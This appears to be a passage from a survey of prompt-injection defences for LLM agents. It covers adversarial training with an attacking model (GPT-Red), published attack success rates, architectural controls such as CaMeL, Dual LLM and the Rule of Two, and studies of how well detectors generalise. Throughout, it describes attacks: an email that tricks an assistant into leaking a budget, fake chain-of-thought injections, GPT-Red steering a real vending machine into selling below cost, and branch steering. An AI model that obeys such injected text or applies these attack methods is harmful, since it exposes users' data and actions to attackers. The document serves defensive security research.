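The researchers then combined the trained model with the warning that had helped to produce its training data, one of eight add-on defences they had tried on Gemini 2.0. They tested the combination on the hardest case, TAP on the calendar. The attack's success rate was 94.6% with training alone, 10.8% with the warning alone on Gemini 2.0, and 6.2% with both. Shi and colleagues emphasise that the combination worked best, but in this test the warning, a few sentences in the prompt, protected the model far more than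 the training did. However, the warning could stop a user from sharing private details with someone they trust, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it works better in their simple test, which has a single forbidden action, than it would against a longer attack.

### Training against a trained attacker

OpenAI has since put much more computing power into the same idea. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learned alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and a defender earned one for resisting the injection and completing the user's task. The defender had to complete the task because it could otherwise resist every attack by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

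OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6, after using weaker forerunners on each production model since GPT-5.3. One forerunner discovered a class of direct attack OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought". The name suggests text that imitates the model's own reasoning, which would fit the confusion about roles that Ye and colleagues measured. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it checked for refusals of legitimate requests and that the training left ordinary capabilities unaffected.

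A model trained against GPT-Red might learn to resist only GPT-Red. OpenAI's best answer to this concern is that GPT-Red is a stronger attacker than people are. In a replica of a public injection contest, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, none of which it had trained on, compared with 13% for human attackers.

### Current success rates

Developers report injection rates in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. The Claude figures below come from Anthropic and from press coverage of its results by VentureBeat and in two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The GPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Gray Swan is a security firm that tests models for several developers.

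| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, Anthropic's adaptive attacker | 100 per environment, each counted separately | 8.0%, or 1.4% with newer safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
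| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6%, or 57.1% at 200 with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, then Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5%, then 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injections by GPT-Red | Average per attempt | 3.77%, then 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 selected attacks | 15 | 27.0%, then 8.5% | OpenAI |

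When successive models take the same test, the newer one does better. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, improved on Opus 4.8 more in resistance to injection than in any other area of its agent safety tests. No attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser-agent scenarios. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but it also said the model was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

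Comparisons across tests are much less reliable. Changes in the test are a more likely explanation than changes in the models for the large swings in Anthropic's browser results. The attack success rate before safeguards was 8.0% for Opus 4.5 and, according to VentureBeat, about 31% for Opus 4.8 half a year later. Two months after that, almost no attacks succeeded. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models score too well on them, so its newest figures have no direct counterpart in older system cards.

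The number of attempts matters as much as the attacker. Gray Swan's 4.7% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 rose to 63% when the attacker could try a hundred times. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen to 99%. The gap suggests that attacks kept failing in some scenarios however often the attacker tried and succeeded fairly soon in others, a difference that an average conceals. The type of task can matter even more, as the two rows for Opus 4.6 show. A company that uses the model to write code would need very different figures from one that lets it control a desktop.

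Safeguards outside the model also account for some of the improvement. Without safeguards, attacks in Anthropic's browser test succeeded 13.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5. Anthropic's newer safeguards reduced these rates to 1.9% and 1.4%. Adding them to Sonnet 4.5 therefore helped more than switching to Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The older safeguards had reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 7.6%.

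In OpenAI's two tests of Astra, the attack success rate fell to about an eighteenth of its previous level against GPT-Red, but only to about a third on Gray Swan's attacks. The tests count attempts differently, so these ratios are rough, but one would expect a gap this wide if training against GPT-Red had helped most against GPT-Red. Gray Swan's test may also be too easy, since it used attacks collected in earlier contests and didn't revise them against Astra.

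TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's results, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones, and only the indirect rate matters for the email assistant.

Google is the hardest of the three to assess. VentureBeat's comparison of developers' safety documents lists no published injection test for the Gemini 3 models, although Google's researchers wrote a detailed account of Gemini 2.5. Outside tests fill part of the gap. In Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5, attacks on the comparison models, which included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, succeeded up to 92% of the time. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard that collects benchmark results, lists May 2026 attack success rates of 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 10.7% for Claude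 Opus 4.6. A leaderboard's copy of a result is less reliable than the original, but Google's models did worse than Anthropic's in both sources.

### Low is not zero

Even if every figure above is accurate, a 0.21% success rate would still give an attacker about 2,100 budgets if the stranger's email reached a million assistants. Willison and David C want safeguards outside the model because of losses like these.

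Contests with human attackers support them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* on a public competition that Gray Swan organised with British and American government institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In it, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

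The people who train these models mostly concede that training isn't a complete defence. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Shi and colleagues cite an academic consensus that training alone can't fully remove this kind of weakness, and say they can't quantify how well their own training protects against unknown attacks. They call such training necessary but not sufficient, and say that nobody should deploy a model with no other defence.

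They say "necessary" because outside controls can't settle every case, so a system needs a model with some sense of which instructions are suspicious. A rule that blocks outgoing documents won't stop an injection that inserts into a summary the claim that the auditors have approved the budget. The assistant is allowed to write summaries, so only the model's judgement can keep the stranger's wording from reaching the employee. This seems to be the strongest reason to harden a model even when good controls are in place.

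They also argue that hardening makes attacks more expensive and so pushes attackers towards methods that are easier to notice. Their results only partly support this. A highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to produce. TAP found its best injection against Gemini 2.5 in 2,160 queries, fewer than the 2,700 for email and 4,320 for the calendar that it needed against Gemini 2.0, although the email injection was much less effective.

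The attacker also doesn't have to make those queries where the victim might notice them. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of the AI-run vending machine in its office, then had it attack the real one. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

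## The case for controls enforced outside the model

If the vending machine's payment software had refused to sell anything below cost, GPT-Red could not have cut a price to 50 cents, however persuasive its prompts were. Advocates of controls outside the model want similar rules for every agent. They expect attackers to deceive the model sometimes, so they try to make harmful actions impossible, or at least require someone to approve them.

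OpenAI compares the agent to a customer support worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer knows that some customers will lie to get a refund, so it gives its staff rules and also runs software that caps the refunds any customer can receive. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls would be placed on a human employee in the agent's position, and to build those.

### Why 99% isn't enough

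In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that stopping 95% or even 99% of attacks is a failing grade, because an attacker's whole job is to find the ones that get through. In a short post, Willison (2025) writes that parameterised queries work every time when programmers apply them correctly, and that correcting a reported mistake restores full protection. He is answering the common objection that no security fix works every time, so 99% is still worth having.

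Rules can fail too, since programmers make mistakes, but correcting a badly written query fixes the flaw permanently. Retraining a detector on the stranger's email may stop that wording, but a different wording could still get through. As with spam filters, this risk matters most when the attacker is after something valuable, such as the draft budget.

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, likewise expects some attacks to keep working, because a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He therefore tells designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

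He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger can't open the company's finance folder, so an assistant processing a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The news site The Record noted that the rule's author accepted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

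OpenAI argued in March 2026 that input filters don't usually catch the most effective attacks, which now look much more like social engineering, the manipulation of people, than strange commands. To recognise the restructuring email that researchers used against ChatGPT as hostile, a filter would have to work out whether last Thursday's meeting happened and whether anyone had authorised the assistant to submit employee details. OpenAI says this is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, but doesn't give a detection rate. The argument fits small text classifiers best. A check like AlignmentCheck, which receives the user's request, can test whether sending the data fits the task without determining whether the email is true.

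*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) adds the historical argument that programmers beat SQL injection and cross-site scripting (a similar attack on web pages) by changing the structure of the software rather than by getting better at recognising malicious text. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because nobody can restructure English in the same way. The controls below govern what an agent does, but they don't make the text it reads any less confusing.

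### Fewer tools and less data

The oldest of these controls is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. An assistant that summarises mail doesn't need permission to send it. But its user will want it to send mail on other days, so *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) proposes setting the limits for each task, prescribing which tools and data the assistant can use.

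Ordinary account permissions don't achieve this. The assistant logs in as the employee, so the mail server would treat the forwarded budget as the employee's own message. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise says that a valid credential may get an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

Progent, an open-source tool, uses a language model to write permission rules for each task from the user's request. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against those rules. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's developers used it to cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

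Coding agents already use a coarser version of this idea. *PlanTwin* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code uses operating-system features to restrict which files and network connections the agent can reach. A deceived agent could still damage the files it can reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation between tasks in the agents it studied, although operating systems have kept programs out of each other's memory for decades. The paper suggests giving each tool call only the data it needs.

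Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning about dangerous combinations into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that requires all three properties must not act on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, which covers only ways of sending data out, so the rule also applies to an agent that could delete the employee's mail.

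Meta gives the example of an email assistant much like the one here. If it processes mail only from trusted senders, the stranger's email never reaches the model. Denying it private data limits what an injection can do, but also limits how much the assistant can help with the inbox. The remaining option is to let it process everything but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

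The list of trusted recipients would keep the assistant from sending the budget outside the company, but it would not make the assistant safe. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that an injection could make the assistant send a coworker a message asking them to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. Exempting internal mail from review would leave that route open.

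### Guarding the way out

OpenAI's source-sink analysis suggests intervening either at the sources of untrusted input or at the sinks, the capabilities that an attacker could misuse. An email assistant has to read strangers' mail, so its designer mostly has to guard the sinks.

Loading a web page or an image is a sink that's easy to overlook, because the request sends the full address to the site's owner, and an address can contain data. An assistant with no permission to send mail could still leak the budget's total by requesting an address with that figure in it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of reputable sites doesn't solve this, because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

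OpenAI's answer, Safe Url, checks the exact address. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web pages and has no access to users' conversations. If the crawler has already recorded the address, the agent may load it automatically, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise, the agent has to try something else, or the user gets a warning before the page opens. OpenAI says that ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to sites whose owners have asked not to have them catalogued.

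The approach is attractive because the lookup works the same way however persuasive the attacker's text is. OpenAI claims only that it stops the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the web address itself. The page may still contain false information or further injections.

It also protects only the features that use it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security blog, warns that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the check and so may leave it out. Security engineers call the component that such a design needs a reference monitor. Narisetty and colleagues list its three classic requirements: the software must consult it on every access, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. A feature that loads images without the check breaks the first requirement.

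### One model plans and another reads

Limits on tools and links leave an agent's planning exposed to hostile text. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed removing that exposure. He wanted an assistant that could update a to-do list from an email without obeying any other instructions in the email. His design uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text and has no tools.

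The privileged model refers to the other model's output only by name. It can have the software display `$email-summary-1` without receiving the summary's text, so nothing in the text can change its plans.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues place this design among six patterns that share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Willison (2025), in a commentary on the paper, says more bluntly that designers should assume anyone who gets text into a model controls everything the model then produces. The patterns would apply to the inbox roughly as follows.

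| Pattern | How it would handle the inbox | What the stranger's email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing, but the model can't write a summary |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it opens any mail | Alter the content that those calls carry |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns only yes or no, for instance on whether it needs a reply | Get itself wrongly sorted |
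| Dual LLM | A model without tools writes the summary, which the planner handles by name | Distort the summary |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Distort values inside the program |
| Context-minimisation | The software discards the user's request after turning it into a search | As much as before, because this pattern guards against hostile text in the user's own request |

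From the first row to the fifth, the assistant becomes more useful and generally gives the attacker more to work with. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept this trade-off. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they design agents that can't attempt arbitrary tasks.

### CaMeL on the email example

The best-known code-then-execute system is CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). A privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program and applies security rules to every tool call.

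For the employee's request to summarise the inbox, the program might be:

```
1  emails  = get_unread_emails()
2  summary = query_quarantined_llm("Summarise these emails", emails)
3  display(summary)
```

The privileged model writes all three lines before any email is fetched, using only the employee's request and the list of tools. At line 1, the interpreter fetches the emails and labels them with their origin, but doesn't pass them to the privileged model. At line 2, the quarantined model processes the emails, including the stranger's request for the budget. The request may fool it completely, but it has no tools and can only return text. At line 3, the interpreter displays that text. No line opens the budget or sends anything, so the budget isn't disclosed, provided that the display doesn't load links or images from the summary.

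Here the fixed program does all the work and the labels do none. They become necessary when the task itself involves sending something. Suppose the employee says, "Send the draft budget to our auditor. Her address is in her last email." The program might be:

```
1  message = find_last_email(name="auditor")
2  address = query_quarantined_llm("Find the auditor's address",
                                   message, output_schema=EmailStr)
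3  budget  = get_file("draft budget")
4  send_email(recipient=address, attachment=budget)
```

Suppose also that the stranger has written under the auditor's name, so line 1 finds the wrong message. At line 2, the quarantined model must return text formatted as an email address, so it can't pass on a smuggled instruction, but it can still return the stranger's address. Line 3 fetches the right file. Under Willison's original design, line 4 would then send the budget to the stranger while still following the plan. Willison says he didn't know about this flaw until he read the CaMeL paper.

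CaMeL's interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it. Write $S(v)$ for the set of sources behind a value $v$, and $R(v)$ for the set of people allowed to read it. In the usual scheme for tracking information through a program, a value computed from $v_1, \dots, v_n$ gets

$$S(v) = S(v_1) \cup \dots \cup S(v_n), \qquad R(v) = R(v_1) \cap \dots \cap R(v_n).$$

Anything derived from the stranger's email therefore counts as coming from the stranger, however many steps later. Only people allowed to read the budget can read anything derived from it.

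Before line 4 runs, the interpreter checks the company's policy for sending mail. The policy might require the recipient to be an allowed reader of the attachment, $\text{address} \in R(\text{budget})$. The stranger isn't one, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the employee. An attacker could still redirect the budget to the wrong person among those allowed to read it. A stricter policy would also require every source in $S(\text{address})$ to be trusted. This would catch the misdirection, but it would also interrupt the employee whenever a genuine address came from an email. The interpreter can enforce either policy, but the company has to choose which one.

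### What the guarantee covers

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow security, which people often confuse. Control-flow integrity means that untrusted text can't change which tool calls a program contains, their order, or the conditions for running them. Data-flow security means that untrusted text can't manipulate the values in those calls or conditions. Separating the planner from the reader provides control-flow integrity but doesn't protect the values, so CaMeL relies on labels and policies for those.

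So the guarantee for the budget is that no email can add a tool call to the program, and no tool call can pass the budget to a recipient whom the policy forbids. It depends on several assumptions:

- *The user's request is trustworthy.* An employee who pastes a paragraph from a web page into the request has given its author a say in the plan.
- *The labels are correct.* Narisetty and colleagues call this the under-specified part of every system they surveyed. In FIDES, a related system, data with a forgotten label counts as trusted.
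- *The policy is correct.* If it lists the stranger as an allowed reader, the interpreter will send the budget.
- *Every tool call goes through the interpreter, and the interpreter has no exploitable bug.*

None of them concerns how clever the attacker's wording is, so this guarantee differs from a low attack success rate, which holds only for attacks like those tested.

Controls outside the model leave many harms unaddressed. For example, a stranger's email could still make the model write in its summary that the auditors have approved the budget. Debenedetti and colleagues say CaMeL does not aim to prevent such attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues expect this gap to matter more as people act on more text written by agents.

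An attacker may also manipulate a choice that the program allows. Foerster and colleagues studied this in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner has to write many branches in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears, and a second model inspects the screen to decide which branch applies. A deceptive page can mislead the second model into choosing a branch that the planner wrote for an innocent purpose but that now leads to a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A policy is little help, because a click at a given position on a screen has no fixed meaning for a rule to refer to. They conclude that any defence against branch steering for such agents will be probabilistic, which is what these designs were meant to avoid.

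Information can also escape through the program's behaviour without passing through any labelled value. For example, whether the program stops with an error can reveal something about the data it was handling. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system.

Another gap appears when an agent keeps material between requests. A summary saved on Monday may contain the stranger's words, and on Tuesday the planner might treat it as the employee's own notes. The system *SPA* (August 2026) keeps the labels attached to saved material, so Tuesday's planner can refer to the summary without receiving its contents.

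### The cost in usefulness

CaMeL loses only a little capability by Debenedetti and colleagues' own figures, although the most common objection to such controls is that an agent this constrained can't do much. As Narisetty and colleagues report those figures, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. It also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which would roughly triple the bill.

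Those figures come from a strong model, OpenAI's o3. *AgentSys* (2026) ran CaMeL on the same benchmark with the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. No attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 30% of tasks even when nobody was attacking. It used 6.09 million tokens, against 2.60 million for Progent. A likely explanation is that the planner has to write a correct program without seeing any of the data, which requires a capable model. If so, CaMeL should perform better as models improve.

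Better models won't help with a task that nobody can plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, so an agent can do well there by sticking to its first plan. The paper introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks, each of which requires replanning and includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a request to log in at checkout. These tasks take 7.1 steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's.

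CaMeL completed far fewer tasks there, as did the other defences that depend on an initial plan. Progent also did much worse, because accurate permission rules are harder to write for a larger set of tools. Two detectors, Protect AI's classifier and PIGuard, couldn't distinguish the helpful instructions from the malicious ones, and agents that used them completed almost no tasks. Li and colleagues judged none of the defences they compared ready for use. Their results are a serious objection to CaMeL, but they give little reason to replace it with a detector.

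How much this matters depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined an email and calendar assistant and thought it very unlikely that the choice or order of its actions should depend on untrusted data. On their view, a sufficiently flexible plan would barely limit such an assistant. That seems right for writing summaries or sending the budget to the auditor, but too optimistic for "deal with anything that needs a reply", where the emails are supposed to determine what happens. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like this the deepest open problem in the field. A plan can include branches for meeting requests and invoices, but not for unforeseen requests.

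To test the limits of branching plans, Foerster and colleagues built a version of CaMeL that operates a computer through its screen. Its plans needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with averages of about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. The system retained at most 57% of the performance of frontier models, but it improved some smaller open models by up to 19%, perhaps because writing out the contingencies helped them.

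Narisetty and colleagues retested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they designed to fool the model that writes Progent's rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45% to 27%, and each task required about 15 times as many calls to a language model. On the office tasks, no attack had succeeded without Progent, yet adding it cut the completion rate from 56% to 29%.

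This was a small test of a weak agent. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds defences of this kind, and they say their modified attack may have failed because it was weak. They also warn that researchers have mostly tested outside controls on fixed sets of attacks, a practice that once made filters and trained models look strong.

### Who writes the policies

Debenedetti and colleagues admit that users must write and maintain CaMeL's security policies. For example, somebody has to decide who may read the draft budget and update the policy when the auditor changes. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence he had seen, but says that relying on users to manage these policies makes him deeply nervous. After two decades in application security, he still hasn't fully worked out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service.

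*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) compared defences on a second benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, but left out CaMeL because its policies and interpreter were too specific to the original benchmark to transfer faithfully. A company using CaMeL would need to adapt both to its own tools.

A model can write the policy, as in Progent. This takes less work than writing it by hand, and Progent can run in front of an existing agent without changes to the agent's code, whereas adopting CaMeL means rebuilding the agent. But a generated policy can be wrong, and a person may not have checked it. *PlanGuard* (2026) avoids written policies. A separate planner, which sees only the user's request and the list of tools, lists the actions the task needs, and ordinary code then checks whether the agent's proposed action exactly matches one of them. Because models don't produce identical commands every time, a second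 stage reviews actions that don't match exactly.

The controls that large developers have built into their products mostly avoid the problem because they need little policy. A sandbox for a coding agent needs a list of folders and network addresses, and Safe Url needs only the crawler's index. OpenAI applies Safe Url to searches and navigation in ChatGPT's research mode and in its Atlas browser. The more ambitious designs do little for an employee whose company hasn't installed such controls. Willison regrets that neither CaMeL nor the six patterns help end users, who can't rebuild the agents they use.

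### Approval fatigue

Most of these designs pass the hard cases to a person. Someone who has approved forty harmless messages may approve the forty-first without reading it. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Meta notes that a design can satisfy the Rule of Two and still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

The best available reply is to ask the employee for approval less often. Safe Url requires no approval for an address its crawler has already found, and CaMeL can send the budget to a recognised auditor without approval. A question about one unfamiliar recipient is also easier to answer than a general request to approve an email. This is plausible, but none of the results above shows how often the employee would be asked in a normal week, or how often they would answer correctly. Narisetty and colleagues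 propose that future tests count approval requests, since a system can get an excellent security score by requiring approval for everything.

Even a careful employee can miss confidential data hidden in an outgoing reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an injection could hide it using characters that don't appear on the screen. They expect approval to be manageable on a desktop but much harder through a voice assistant, where the employee would have to listen to each draft. An agent that works through the inbox overnight has nobody to approve its actions, and Meta concedes that its rule doesn't fit such background work well.

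## How detectors perform on attacks unlike their training data

A detector can miss an attack even when the attacker doesn't know it exists and so, unlike an adaptive attacker, hasn't revised the attack to evade it. Suppose a company trains a detector on public collections of attacks, tests it on other examples from the same collections, and installs it in front of the email assistant. The stranger's polite request for the draft budget may resemble nothing in those collections, so the detector could miss it.

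Harmless text can also differ from a detector's training data. A detector trained on questions to chatbots, for example, may never have processed a law firm's correspondence and could wrongly flag much of it.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Developers usually test a classifier by cross-validation. They shuffle their data, split it into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Each test uses texts that weren't in the training data but came from the same sources.

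Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, measured how much this flatters a detector. The experiment used 18 public datasets with 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. They covered requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, indirect injections, and harmless text such as office email from the energy company Enron. Fomin trained linear probes, the kind of detector that PIShield uses, first in ordinary cross-validation and then with one entire dataset missing each time. The result for a missing dataset $D_i$ is

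$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i},\, D_i\right),$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i}$ is a probe trained on every dataset except $D_i$, and LODO stands for leave-one-dataset-out.

The main metric was AUC, where 1 means that every attack scores higher than every harmless text and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets it wasn't trained on. Given 1,000 pairs of an attack and a harmless text, the probe would score the harmless text higher in about 4 pairs in cross-validation and about 88 on the unfamiliar datasets.

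Across four models from three families, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. All four probes scored at least 0.996 in cross-validation, so it was hard to tell from those scores that the two on small Qwen models would fall to 0.845 and 0.829.

Six of the datasets have an official test portion, which Fomin used to compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sources.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
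|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Office email, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, half of it harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, 60% harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | Overridden instructions, 63% harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, 70% harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% |

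The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. The Enron row matters most for the email assistant. Every message in it is harmless, so every error is a false alarm. The false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the probe hadn't trained on Enron's email. At those rates, the probe would flag about 35 messages in an inbox of 200 harmless ones, instead of one or two.

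Eleven of the datasets are either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can classify their examples correctly just by recognising the dataset. Fomin still found an average drop of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless text, so this shortcut does not explain the whole drop.

### What the probes had learned

To test how easily a probe could recognise a dataset, Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

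For this analysis, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a very long list of features. Only a few features are active for any one text, and each ideally corresponds to one concept, such as role-play. A classifier gives each feature $j$ a weight $w_j$. Fomin measured how much of that weight survives when a dataset goes missing:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j},$$

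where $w_j^{(-i)}$ is the weight after training without dataset $D_i$. A feature whose weight falls from 10 to 3 without one particular dataset has a retention of 0.3. Fomin called anything below 0.5 a shortcut. On Llama, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts (28%), and on Gemma, 22 of 50 were (44%). The cutoff is arbitrary, and on Llama the share would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 or 56% with 0.7.

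Deleting the shortcut features changed the average AUC on Llama by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these particular features cause the drop.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies for classifiers that rely too much on the source of their data. Giving more weight to texts from small datasets slightly lowered accuracy. Training the probe against an adversarial classifier that predicted the dataset gained 0.4 points, but the results were unstable. The best remedy, deleting the shortcuts on Gemma, gained 0.7 points, which was still far too little to close the gap.

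Removing the 16 directions in the model's activity that best identified the dataset lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject's attack emails but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a collection of attacks hidden in tool results. The signals that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, and a developer can't simply remove one and keep the other. However, Fomin didn't search exhaustively for good settings, and a better method may exist.

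Fomin's collection included three datasets of indirect injections. A probe tested on one of them averaged 62.3% accuracy when it had trained on the other two, and 61.6% when it had trained on none of the three. On LLMail-Inject, accuracy was 9.9 points higher when the other two were left out of training. This suggests that examples of indirect injection from one source may do very little to help a detector recognise indirect injection from another, which is discouraging for anyone who expects retraining to solve distribution shift (a later section takes up that question).

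### Deployed detectors at the same false positive rate

Detectors that companies already use could do better than an experimental probe. To compare them fairly, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless text as each of those detectors. The probe never trained on the dataset it was tested on.

| Harmless texts flagged | Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | Extraction attempts caught |
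|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | PromptGuard 2 | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| 0.4% | Probe | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| 3.0% | Llama Guard 3 | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| 3.0% | Probe | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| 4.4% | Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| 4.4% | Probe | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

Fomin claims in the summary that the probe beats all three on indirect injections, but in these figures PromptGuard 2 is well ahead at its own setting. Fomin gives no result for PromptGuard 2 at a looser threshold, so the comparison doesn't show which would be better for a company that can tolerate 3% false alarms. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, did far better than the probe on the task it was built for, catching 97.4% of harmful requests compared with the probe's 63.9%.

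PromptGuard 2 performed best here, but all the detectors did poorly. It missed 63% of indirect injections, whereas Meta reported that it missed 2.5% of explicit jailbreaks in a private test.

The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on which of four prompts it was given. When told to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% but also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. One of PromptArmor's attractions is that operators can edit the judge's prompt to suit a new application, but they could easily make the judge worse without noticing. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, though, and Shi and colleagues found that larger, newer judges missed fewer injections and flagged fewer harmless inputs.

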